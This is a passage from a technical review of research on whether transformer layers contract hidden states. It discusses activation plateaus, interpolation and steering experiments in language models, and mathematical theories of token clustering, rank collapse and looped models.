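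A linear network could also give an exponent above 2 for a single pair. If $J$ is the combined Jacobian of the layers and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two directions, the squared response contains the term $2x_1x_2\,(Jd_1\cdot Jd_2)$, which the fitted formula leaves out. If the cosine between the two effects is only −0.09, an even mixture has to go 4.8 percent farther, as if the exponent were about 2.3. Reversing one direction would make the cosine positive and lower the fitted exponent to about 1.8. Whether a "wealth" direction points toward wealth or poverty is arbitrary, so such cases should mostly balance out in the median over the 318 pairs. Testing every pair with both signs would remove the doubt.

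Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give two other interpretations of their results. Plateaus could reflect broad basins of attraction that make the model robust, with or without error correction, or real states could lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, with later layers moving slightly displaced states back onto it. Both interpretations are closer to the attractor hypothesis than error correction by thresholds is, but the exponent can't be used to distinguish them because it describes the shape of the plateau's edge, not what happens to a state inside the plateau.

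The result also does not require the late layers. The exponent stayed above 2 when the researchers measured the response at layer 30 of Gemma's 42 instead of near the end, so the selectivity is already present before the last quarter of the model. They also displaced states at layers 5, 10 and 20, but at none in the last third.

### Layers that oppose the previous layer

If layers cancel a displacement, the cancellation must appear in the updates they write to the hidden state. Patrawala and colleagues compared the updates of adjacent layers over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine between one layer's update and the next was about −0.2 on average and sometimes as low as −0.4. If the two updates have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Updates of layers farther apart were mostly unrelated or pointed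 the same way. The opposition between adjacent layers comes mainly from the MLP blocks. It is learned, since in OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 percent of training and had appeared by 21 percent.

This opposition shrinks differences only if a layer cancels more when the previous layer has written more. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's update from zero to twice its normal length and recorded what the next layer wrote. The next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly with the size of the update. When they removed the update, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing update, partly replacing it. Changing the update displaces the hidden state, so these results show that the next layer pushes against the displacement.

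It is less clear how much of the change remains, because the reported measurements are cosines, not lengths. Suppose both updates have length 1, and doubling the first moves the cosine from −0.2 to −0.4 without changing the length of the second. The next layer then cancels 0.2 of the added length of 1, so 80 percent of the displacement remains.

The response also varies between directions. Patrawala and colleagues took the Jacobian $R$ of a layer's update and averaged it with its transpose, which gives a symmetric matrix with real eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer writes the exact negative of a small change, and a positive eigenvalue means it reinforces the change. Among the directions most prominent in the previous layer's update, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5. For adjacent layers that did not oppose each other, they clustered around 0.

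About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. That is broadly in line with the Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed in 2026, in which most modes in Llama's middle layers did not expand. But averaging a matrix with its transpose can hide stretching. For

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-2\\2&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

both eigenvalues of the averaged matrix are −0.5, which looks like correction in every direction. Yet the full layer, $I+R$, makes every offset about twice as long, because it rotates the offset while stretching it.

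Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, having gathered more context, removes those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but the correct one. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, two states that differ only in a removed feature move closer together, while states that differ in a kept feature stay apart or separate further. The states would then contract only in some directions and over a single step.

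It would also be mostly too early to count as late-layer contraction, since the opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It cannot be the general cause of activation plateaus either, because GPT-2, where Heimersheim and Mendel discovered them, is one of the two model families in which adjacent layers do not oppose each other.

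## Experiments that interpolate between two hidden states

Moving a hidden state in a random direction shows how far its activation plateau extends, but not what lies beyond it. Interpolation experiments instead move the state toward the hidden state of a second prompt. If each of the two states has its own basin, later layers should move some of the states between them toward one and the rest toward the other.

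### How the experiment works

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim give the example prompts "The house was big" and "The house was in". Only the last token differs, and causal masking keeps the states of earlier tokens identical, so the last token's state contains the whole difference between the prompts. The experimenter records this state for both prompts after an early layer and computes a series of states between the two. The experimenter then reruns the prompt with each intermediate state in place of the original and records the resulting state $x$ at a later layer.

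A straight path between the two states passes through unusually short states. The midpoint between two perpendicular states of equal length is only 71 percent as long as either. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore rotate the state from one direction to the other and change its length evenly along the way.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the states that the two unmodified prompts reach at the later layer. The relative distance

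$$d=\frac{|x-A|}{|x-A|+|x-B|}$$

is 0 when $x$ is at $A$ and 1 when it is at $B$. If the layers treat every step of the path alike, $d$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. If there are two plateaus, $d$ stays near 0, jumps, and then stays near 1.

Two quite different sets of layers can produce the same jump. In the table below, the two states start 10 units apart, and all states stay on one line. In the column "plateaus shrink", the layers shrink the four units nearest each end to a tenth of their length and stretch the two units in the middle. In the column "only the middle stretches", the layers leave those eight outer units unchanged and stretch the middle two 46-fold.

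| Distance from the first state at the start | $d$ at the start | Distance from $A$ at the end: plateaus shrink | Distance from $A$ at the end: only the middle stretches | $d$ at the end, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 9.6 | 96 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 9.8 | 98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 |

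A plateau in $d$ shows that the layers stretch the boundary much more than the regions on either side of it, whether or not those regions shrink. When only the middle stretches, no two states get closer together. A state that started 4 away from end $A$ is still 4 away from it, but $d$ falls from 0.40 to 0.04 because the ends have moved from 10 to 100 apart. If every distance then grew tenfold, the state would be 40 away from $A$, and the curve of $d$ would look the same.

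For a state on the line between $A$ and $B$, the raw distance from $A$ is $d\,|A-B|$. This distance shrinks between the two layers only if $d$ falls by a larger factor than $|A-B|$ grows. The norms of hidden states grow with depth, which usually increases $|A-B|$, so a plot of $d$ would need to include $|A-B|$ at both layers to count as evidence of contraction.

The intermediate states can also leave the line, and Shinkle and Heimersheim point out that two states far apart can have the same relative distance $d$. With $A$ at (0, 0) and $B$ at (10, 0), the states (5, 0) and (5, 100) both have $d=0.5$. This matters little on a plateau, since the distance from $A$ to any state with $d=0.05$ is at most 5.6 percent of $|A-B|$.

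### The boundary sharpens with training

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used this design to compare models of different sizes and at different stages of training. They tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from a collection of English books. For each pair, they moved the last token's state after the first layer in 50 steps along a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. They measured how far the state after the last layer moved from its starting point, as a fraction of the distance at the end of the path.

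In untrained models the curves were close to straight. They became steeper in the middle during training, and the steepening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. Among trained models, larger ones had sharper jumps. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions; they are also called activation plateaus. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

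When the interpolation follows a straight line between two perpendicular states of equal length, the direction of the state turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. A block responds to direction, so this alone should make the curve somewhat steeper in the middle. The untrained models control for this effect. Their curves are nearly straight even though the direction turns in the same way, so the sharp jumps must come from what the model has learned.

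The median curve can sharpen because the model forms more regions, so that more pairs have a boundary between them, or because the existing boundaries become narrower. Janiak and colleagues add that the jumps of different pairs could move toward the same point on the path, which would sharpen the median without sharpening any single curve. To look at the regions directly, they took a plane through three real states in OLMo-7B and coloured each point according to which of the three states' outputs its own output resembled. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, patches of solid colour formed, the borders between them narrowed, and in some planes a patch seemed to split in two.

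Sharp boundaries also occur outside language models. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found that networks trained to classify stretch the space along the borders between classes, while very wide networks with random weights treat the input space highly symmetrically. Training a language model to choose between tokens could produce sharp boundaries in the same way. It can do this by stretching the space near a border, without pulling states toward the centre of a region.

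Janiak and colleagues also suggest that prompts with similar meanings share a region. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the curve was nearly straight between two prompts about a dusty book, one ending in "mist" and the other in "dust", but it jumped between two prompts about a house, one ending in "very" and the other in "in". The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish similar prompts more precisely.

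The larger sample supports a narrower conclusion. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 (a straight line has a slope of 1) always had the same last token, and pairs with a slope above 10 had different ones. One of the low-slope pairs ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little except the word "the". After only one layer, a token's state probably still depends mainly on the token itself, so these two states may start close together, and almost any smooth function looks straight over a path that short.

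A straight curve also doesn't show whether the two prompts converge, because dividing by the distance at the end of the path gives the same line whether the layers shrink the gap between the endpoints to a tenth or widen it tenfold. Testing whether similar prompts contract within a shared region would require the distances before this division.

### Layers and MLP blocks

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the jump builds up gradually, and late layers sharpen it less than early ones do. To isolate the effect of depth, Shinkle and Heimersheim interpolated at different layers and always recorded the same number of layers later.

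Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the late layers' updates in Llama 3.1 70B are mostly smaller relative to the state. A small update can't change relative distances much, which may be why the late layers have less effect. Janiak and colleagues saw the same tendency in the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, where interpolating after layer 7 gave a smoother curve than after layer 1, though the curve still had a clear jump.

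Shinkle and Heimersheim next asked which blocks create the plateaus. They froze one kind of block at a time by replacing its output at each layer with its average over all steps of the path. The plateaus disappeared when they froze the MLP blocks, but the curves changed little when they froze the attention blocks.

The disappearance of the plateaus when the MLP blocks are frozen is less surprising than it looks, because the curve stays straight if no block responds to the interpolation, and only attention can still respond. Attention could in principle produce a jump, since the softmax can switch a token's attention abruptly from one place to another, but in this experiment it does not. The result with frozen attention is more informative because it shows that the MLP blocks can produce the plateaus almost by themselves.

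Normalisation was another possible explanation, because states in GPT-2 Large become shorter near the boundary, and normalising a short state magnifies any change to it. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation. The curves were almost identical. However, those researchers had made this version by fine-tuning the ordinary model, so its MLP blocks may have taken over a role that normalisation had played. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start could behave differently.

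The Jacobians of the MLP blocks suggest a mechanism. At each step of the path, Shinkle and Heimersheim computed the overall size of each block's Jacobian, the matrix that relates small changes in the block's input to changes in its output. It peaked at the boundary in layer after layer. The number of MLP neurons that switched on or off per unit of distance also rose there. In their account, the modest peaks in each layer multiply into a sharp one. If every layer stretches differences at the boundary by a factor of 1.1 and leaves those on the plateaus unchanged, the boundary is 17 times as wide after 30 layers.

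This mechanism fits the case in which only the middle stretches. On a plateau the MLP Jacobian is small, so a change in the state passes through the layer with its size nearly unchanged. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured the size of the Jacobian but not its direction, so the MLP could still cancel some of the change on the plateaus, but a plateau in $d$ can occur without this cancellation.

A region covers many different patterns of active neurons, so switching neurons alone don't define the regions. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates, which control how much each MLP neuron contributes, changed sign between the two ends of a path. The output usually crossed only one visible boundary along the way.

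### Circles of constant length

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, replaced the path between two states with a full circle around the origin. For a state $x$ of length $r$ and a unit vector $u$ at right angles to it, the circle is

$$\gamma(\theta)=r\left(\frac{x}{r}\cos\theta+u\sin\theta\right).$$

Every point has the same length, so differences in length cannot affect the comparison. Finlayson and colleagues passed each point through one or more layers $f$ and measured the speed $|\tfrac{d}{d\theta}f(\gamma(\theta))|$, the distance the output moves per unit of angle. Where the speed is low, nearby inputs stay relatively close together. They call such a stretch a basin, in the loose sense of the word, because states in a low-speed region need not converge to an attractor.

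The layers bring neighbouring states closer together only where the speed is below $r$, because a point on the original circle moves $r$ units per radian. Finlayson and colleagues do not apply this threshold. They define compression relative to the surrounding parts of the circle, so on a circle of radius 20 they would count a speed of 30 between two peaks of 90 as a basin, although distances there have grown by half.

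The experiments compared natural states, from web pages and other documents, with several kinds of synthetic states. The most demanding control was a set of "Gaussian" states, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as natural states. These have the same shared vector and dominant directions as natural states, so anisotropy is unlikely to explain any difference between the two. "Shuffled" states combine coordinates from different natural states, which preserves the mean and spread of each coordinate but not the relations between coordinates.

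A circle through one state did not separate the groups by speed. Natural and synthetic states both lay in a slow stretch, with peaks about 90 degrees away for natural ones. The difference appeared on circles through two states. Between two natural states the speed rose to a barrier, while two synthetic states usually lay in one shared slow stretch. For 128 new pairs, Finlayson and colleagues tested how well the height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones. The AUROC, the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, was as follows (0.5 is chance):

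| Model | Natural against Gaussian | Natural against shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

The barriers appeared only after several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama. After a single layer, natural and synthetic pairs looked alike. This agrees with the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large and extends that finding to newer models.

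A barrier shows that the layers push natural states apart, but not that they draw the surrounding states in. A simpler explanation for the barrier is that natural states activate specific sets of MLP neurons, which write different things into the residual stream. Between two natural states, the model has to switch from one set to the other, and the output changes quickly where it switches. Gaussian states may activate few neurons strongly, which would leave little to switch. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports a result that is consistent with this explanation. The plateaus around synthetic states became more pronounced when the states' features had the same similarities to one another as the features of a real state.

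### Do synthetic states become natural?

Finlayson and colleagues also followed synthetic states through the model. Natural states in the middle layers lengthen moderately from layer to layer, while Gaussian and shuffled states shorten at many layers. Over further layers, their growth rate gradually approaches the natural rate. States with a random direction and a natural length grow very fast at first, then slowly, then at close to the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that routes synthetic states toward natural regions.

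The shortening is good evidence that the layers remove part of the synthetic state. Suppose a state of length 20 receives an update of length 6. An update at right angles to the state would lengthen it to 20.9. To shorten the state, the update must have a cosine with it below −0.15, which is far beyond chance level in 4,096 dimensions. The shortening does not show that two nearby synthetic states approach each other, because the layers could remove the same vector from both.

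The later return to natural growth is weaker evidence. If the layers add 60 units of ordinary content at right angles to a synthetic state of length 20, the sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the added content. The sum would probably grow like a natural state from then on, although it still contains the whole synthetic state. Both this dilution and a real correction would bring the growth rate back to normal. Measuring the distance from the synthetic state to the nearest natural states at each layer would distinguish them better.

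The difference between natural and synthetic states also fades toward the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the growth of a state's length separated natural from Gaussian states with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 18, but only 0.76 at layer 28 and 0.56 at layer 31. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was still 0.97 at layer 26, then fell to chance at the end. By this measure, some late layers still affect natural and synthetic states differently, but the last few hardly do. The barrier tests and basin maps mostly cover layers 16 to 21, in the middle of these models.

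### Steering between regions

The strongest causal evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to hidden states to change what a model writes. Finlayson and colleagues computed the average state at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B for English and for Chinese Wikipedia articles. Adding the difference between the averages to a state from an English text often makes the model continue in Chinese.

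Along this direction, the speed through layers 16 to 19 had two minima with a barrier between them. States in the slow region around the first minimum led to English tokens, and states in the region around the second led to Chinese tokens. If steering works by carrying a state across the barrier, a fixed dose should fail when it leaves the state short of the second region or pushes it past. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a dose for each state that moved it to the deepest minimum in the steering direction.

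They compared this adaptive method with the plain difference between the averages, and with a fixed dose tuned on 1,000 states from English Wikipedia. An "oracle" that tried different doses and kept the best one for each state gave an upper limit. They tested on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese or from another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

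| Dose | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other language | Other pages: Chinese | Other pages: other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned, fixed | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

On the other web pages, the adaptive dose produced 19 percent fewer tokens in the wrong language and 4 percent more Chinese tokens than the tuned dose. These are the figures in Finlayson and colleagues' summary. On Wikipedia, where they had tuned the fixed dose, the gains were only 6 and 2 percent. Measured by Chinese tokens, the adaptive dose closed 41 percent of the gap between the tuned dose and the oracle on the other pages, and 9 percent on Wikipedia.

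The slow regions help predict where a steered state will have the intended effect, and they do so better on text unlike the tuning data. The size of the improvement depends partly on other features of the adaptive method. That method applies no steering if the only second minimum lies in the opposite direction, which often happens when the model is already about to write Chinese. A fixed dose has no such rule and ignores how far each state starts from the Chinese average. A fairer comparison would give the fixed method the same stopping rule and include a dose that moves each state up to the Chinese average along the steering direction. If the adaptive method still did better, the improvement would have to come from the minima themselves.

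Even then, the test would not establish contraction. It compares outputs after the experimenter has placed a state at a minimum, but doesn't check whether the later layers bring together states that start at different points in the same region. A region could reliably lead to Chinese tokens even if the later layers preserved all the distances between states within it, as in the table where only the middle stretches.

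In Llama 3 8B Instruct, states from answers that complied with a request and those that refused it also lay in different slow regions. When Finlayson and colleagues moved the state of only the first answer token into the refusal region, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue, and the states of the following tokens tended to lie in that region too. This persistence is across generated tokens, so it does not show that a displaced state settles across the layers of a single forward pass.

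In some of their experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed the earlier text and left only the marker at the beginning of the sequence. This isolated the MLP blocks, since attention contributed little to the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The profiles of length growth looked similar with the full text. But the plots that link the English and Chinese regions to the model's output also use the shortened context, so attention could not restore information from the preceding words. In a full prompt, English text before the steered token might pull the later layers back toward English.

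### The path can create the jump

Intermediate states on a straight line or a circle may be unlike any the model normally produces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, a late layer. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the hidden states for all questions with the same answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop. They then moved the state from one day to another in 50 steps, either straight across the loop or along a smooth curve through the averages.

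On the straight path, the prediction jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. Along the curve, the probability moved steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Months, letters and ages showed the same contrast. A jump between two states can therefore depend on the path, so a barrier on the straight path does not prove that a barrier surrounds each state.

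Wurgaft and colleagues compared predictions, not later hidden states, and only a few layers remained after layer 28 to sharpen a boundary. Their result doesn't rule out plateaus along the curve at earlier layers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that late states for different answers sit in isolated basins with no usable states between them. Distances along the curve also closely matched distances between the output distributions. For weekdays, the correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. At this depth, the states seem to keep a graded order that separate point attractors would erase. Finlayson and colleagues themselves expect that very similar states may lie along such a surface instead of in separate basins.

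### What an average over pairs can hide

If regions shrink, the boundaries between them stretch, and an average over all pairs of states mixes the two effects. For example, four states from the first table start at 1, 3, 7 and 9 units from the first endpoint, and the layers that shrink the plateaus move them to 0.1, 0.3, 9.7 and 9.9. The distance within each region falls from 2 to 0.2, but the average over all six pairs rises from 4.7 to 6.5. If the layers also made every distance 28 percent shorter, the average would stay at 4.7, and an experimenter who measured only the average would conclude that the layers neither contract nor expand.

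The pairs of prompts that matter are those that share a region, and they become rare when a model has many regions. With 100 equally common regions, only 1 percent of random pairs would share one, so the average distance between random prompts would mostly reflect the separation between regions. Schulte and Rügamer measured nearest neighbours among 10,000 prompts and found that their raw distances grew with depth, but even these neighbours could lie in different regions if a model has many more than 10,000 regions.

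Jacobians at natural states have the opposite bias. According to the interpolation experiments, natural states lie on plateaus, so their Jacobians describe the inside of a region and miss the boundary. If the plateaus shrank in raw distance, the shrinking should be easiest to find in these Jacobians. Fernando and Guitchounts counted many expanding modes in late layers, which counts against the idea that late plateaus contract, although they ran each layer on a single token without its context. A direct check would measure the speed at a natural state in the last third of a model, with the full prompt in place, and divide it by the radius of the circle. A value below 1 in most directions would mean that the plateau contracts.

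## Mathematical models: clustering tokens and repeated layers

Experiments on trained language models have not settled whether late layers contract hidden states, but mathematicians have proved contraction in simpler systems with some of a transformer's parts. In the best-studied system, the tokens of a prompt attract one another until they coincide. Other researchers have built language models that apply one block many times. Such a model can have an attractor in the exact sense, and running the model for more steps can reveal it.

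### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token as a point on the unit sphere and depth as continuous time. Token $x_i$ moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens in its sequence:

$$\dot x_i = P_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}\right).$$

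Here $\dot x_i$ is the token's velocity, and $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$, which keeps the token on the sphere. The number $\beta$ sets how selective attention is. At $\beta=0$ every token attends equally to all tokens, and at large $\beta$ it attends mostly to itself and its nearest neighbours.

A real attention block compares tokens through two learned matrices, $Q$ and $K$, and applies a third, $V$, to the vectors it averages. In this model all three are the identity matrix at every depth. The model also has no MLP blocks or causal masking.

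By the clustering theorem, in three or more dimensions all tokens converge to a single point as time goes to infinity, for any $\beta\ge 0$ and almost every starting arrangement. Exceptions, such as two exactly opposite tokens, have probability zero. If all tokens start in one half of the sphere, they converge exponentially fast, and this holds for any $Q$ and $K$ as long as $V$ is the identity. Randomly placed tokens all start in one half of the sphere with probability one if there are no more tokens than dimensions.

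When $\beta=0$ and two tokens start at right angles, the equation has an exact solution, in which the cosine of the angle between them at time $t$ is $\tanh t$. The angle falls from 90 degrees to 40 at $t=1$, 15 at $t=2$ and 6 at $t=3$. With $\beta=5$, the tokens mostly attend to themselves, so the cosine takes until about $t=17$ to reach 0.9, compared with $t=1.5$ when $\beta=0$.

Comparing this with a real network requires converting time into layers. If each of 32 layers adds a tenth of the weighted average to a state of length one, the network covers 3.2 units of time. The cosine ends at 0.997 for $\beta=0$ and at 0.05 for $\beta=5$. The theorem gives the same limit in both cases, but only the network with $\beta=0$ would look clustered at its last layer.

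With three tokens, two can merge long before the third joins them. If the tokens start at 0, 20 and 120 degrees on a circle, with $\beta=9$, the gap between the first two initially closes at 0.25 radians per unit of time, while the third moves toward them at less than 0.00003. The first two merge quickly, and the third barely moves for thousands of units. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes this as the general pattern, in which tokens spend a long time in several clusters before these merge into one. A network of a few dozen layers might show the temporary clusters, but they aren't attractors of the mathematical model, because tokens eventually leave them.

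### Normalisation does the contracting

The particle model rescales every token to length one after each step, but current language models normalise only the copy passed to each block. This difference changes what the theorem implies about distances.

With $\beta=0$, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) both receive the same average, (0.5, 0.5), and become (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.6, but their raw distance is still 1.41. The particle model then shrinks both tokens back to length one, and only this step brings them closer together. In a pre-norm residual stream, the raw distance would stay at 1.41 through every later layer while the angle shrank toward zero.

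Larger values of $\beta$ do not help. The weighted average that token $x$ receives is the gradient of a convex function,

$$\phi(x)=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_j e^{\beta\,x\cdot x_j},$$

and the gradient $u$ of a convex function satisfies $(u(x)-u(y))\cdot(x-y)\ge 0$. So for two residual-stream states of equal length, the updates never point against the difference between them. Attention with identity matrices can leave their raw distance alone or increase it, but it can't reduce it. What the theorem predicts for a pre-norm model is therefore angular contraction caused by a growing shared component, which is the effect that anisotropy produces in measurements.

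Learned matrices could change this. Geshkovski and colleagues show, for instance, that the tokens repel each other and spread over the sphere when $V=-I$. A trained $V$ may attract along some directions and repel along others, so the model cannot be used to predict in general whether a trained attention block reduces the differences between tokens.

### Different prompts never interact

Studies of attractors in language models mostly compare the last tokens of different prompts, but the particle model covers only the tokens of one prompt, which exert no force on tokens from other prompts.

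Suppose prompt A has tokens at 0 and 40 degrees on a circle and prompt B has tokens at 90 and 130. Each prompt's tokens merge at their midpoint, A's at 20 degrees and B's at 110. A's second token and B's first start 50 degrees apart and end 90 degrees apart, even though each prompt has collapsed to a single point. Whether two prompts converge depends on where their tokens began, and the theorem gives no reason to expect prompts with the same meaning to converge more than others.

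Under causal masking, the first token can attend only to itself, so with identity matrices it never moves, and the second token converges to it. If every prompt began with the same marker token, the second tokens of all prompts would approach the same point. This would be convergence between prompts, but it would not depend on their content.

### Pure attention loses the differences between tokens

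An earlier result concerns attention with no residual connection at all. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, stacked attention blocks so that each block's output replaces the tokens instead of being added to them. They proved that the tokens then become identical extremely fast. Let $r_l$ measure how far the token vectors at layer $l$ are from being all the same. Then

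$$r_{l+1}\le c\,r_l^3,$$

where the constant $c$ grows with the size of the weights and the number of attention heads. With $c=1$ and $r=0.5$ at the start, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. The researchers call this *rank collapse*, because the matrix of token vectors ends up with rank one.

The decline speeds up because attention weights are computed from the tokens. When the tokens are nearly alike, they all attend in nearly the same way, so each receives almost the same average. The guarantee holds only when $r$ starts small. With $r=2$ and $c=1$, the bound rises to 8 and then 512, so it rules nothing out. In experiments, Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside the range where the bound guarantees it.

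Residual connections remove the guarantee because they create a path that skips every block and carries the original tokens to the end of the network. With them, there are infinitely many choices of weights for which $r$ never shrinks, the simplest being $V = 0$. This does not establish whether trained weights have that property. The particle model also has a residual connection, but its tokens still collapse in angle because it uses identity matrices, which are not among the choices that prevent collapse.

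MLP blocks slow the collapse by multiplying $c$ by the largest factor by which they can stretch a difference. Layer normalisation does not prevent the collapse. To test the theory, Dong and colleagues ran 32 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. When they removed the residual connections, the tokens became nearly identical within a few layers, whether or not the models had been trained. MLP blocks seemed to have little effect in this test, but without residual connections they receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

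### From identity matrices to random and trained ones

Geshkovski and colleagues also simulated their model with random $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and found similar clustering. They then tested a trained model, ALBERT XLarge, which applies the same weights at each of its 24 layers. For one Wikipedia paragraph, they plotted the cosines between all pairs of tokens. More pairs approached a cosine of 1 toward the last layer, and still more did when they ran the model for 48 layers. One paragraph is weak evidence, and because the plot was made without centring, a vector shared by all tokens would produce the same result.

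Ordinary transformers have different weights at every layer, so an attracting point could move before the tokens reach it. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, studied the extreme case, an attention-only model with independent random weights in every layer and head, as before training. The tokens can still cluster. When attention is nearly uniform, the dimension is large and all cosines start above zero, the average cosine $u$ approximately follows

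$$\dot u = u(1-u),$$

which carries it toward 1. Every token receives nearly the same random vector from each layer, and this shared vector, together with the normalisation after each step, pulls their directions together. No single layer has to contract anything.

This clustering can take very many layers. If each layer adds the average of its heads' outputs, scaled by a step size $\eta$, then $L$ layers with $H$ heads cover roughly $\eta^2L/H$ units of time in this equation. Raising the average cosine from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 2.2 units, or about 7,000 layers with $\eta=0.1$ and 32 heads. Koubbi and colleagues also found conditions under which tokens hardly move for a long time, for example when attention is very selective and the tokens start almost evenly spread. The large step-by-step randomness they assume holds exactly only before training, so the result describes the untrained architecture.

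Informal experiments in 2026 compared trained and random weights in real architectures. In GPT-2 Large with random weights, most pairs of tokens in a prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer. With trained weights, about half the tokens still belonged to a cluster, but the clusters were smaller, more numerous and farther apart. In ALBERT with trained weights, the tokens stayed apart for about as many layers as the model had in training, then collapsed when it ran for more layers.

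Trained transformers cluster their tokens, but training mostly works against collapse. The number of clusters is weaker evidence, because the algorithm counted even two nearby tokens as a cluster. In trained GPT-2 Large, tokens moved apart through most of the network and came closer again only near the end. This late change may only reflect norm growth along a shared direction, since the shared vector that Adler and colleagues measured in GPT-2 also grows fastest there.

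Theory that includes training puts the spreading in the last layers instead. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, added a trainable MLP-like term and random noise to the particle model, with the attention weights fixed. Training minimised a loss on the final tokens plus a penalty on large weights. Let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which an energy exceeds its minimum, which the tokens reach when they are clustered. For a network of depth $T$ with optimal weights, they proved that

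$$\Delta_t\le C\big(e^{-at}+e^{-a(T-t)}\big).$$

The bound is tiny in the middle of a deep network and larger at both ends. With $C=1$, $a=0.5$ and $T=32$, it is 0.0007 halfway through and about 1 at the last layer. Attention clusters the tokens early without increasing the weights, and they stay clustered because moving them would require larger weights. Large weights are worthwhile only near the output, where they spread the tokens in the way the loss requires.

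The bound allows this late escape but does not require it. A separate theorem shows that the escape can begin after a single step of gradient descent, because the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens toward the earlier layers. The theorems also require tokens that already lean toward a cluster at the start. Isobe and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated particles (64 in a plane in the main runs) and do not claim to have measured it in pretrained transformers. Still, their result shows that attention can favour clustering at every layer while the trained network moves its tokens apart in the last layers.

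### Models that repeat one block

A looped model applies the same block $R$ many times, so it has a single map whose fixed points one can look for. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers first turn the prompt into vectors $e$. A block of four layers then updates a state $s$, which starts as random noise:

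$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}).$$

Two more layers turn the last state into a prediction. With 32 repetitions, the average in training, the model has an effective depth of 132 layers.

A fixed point is a state $s^*$ that further repetitions leave unchanged, so $s^*=R(e,s^*)$. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) interprets such a state as the end of the reasoning process and explains that stable fixed points keep a model from oscillating or diverging when it runs longer than usual.

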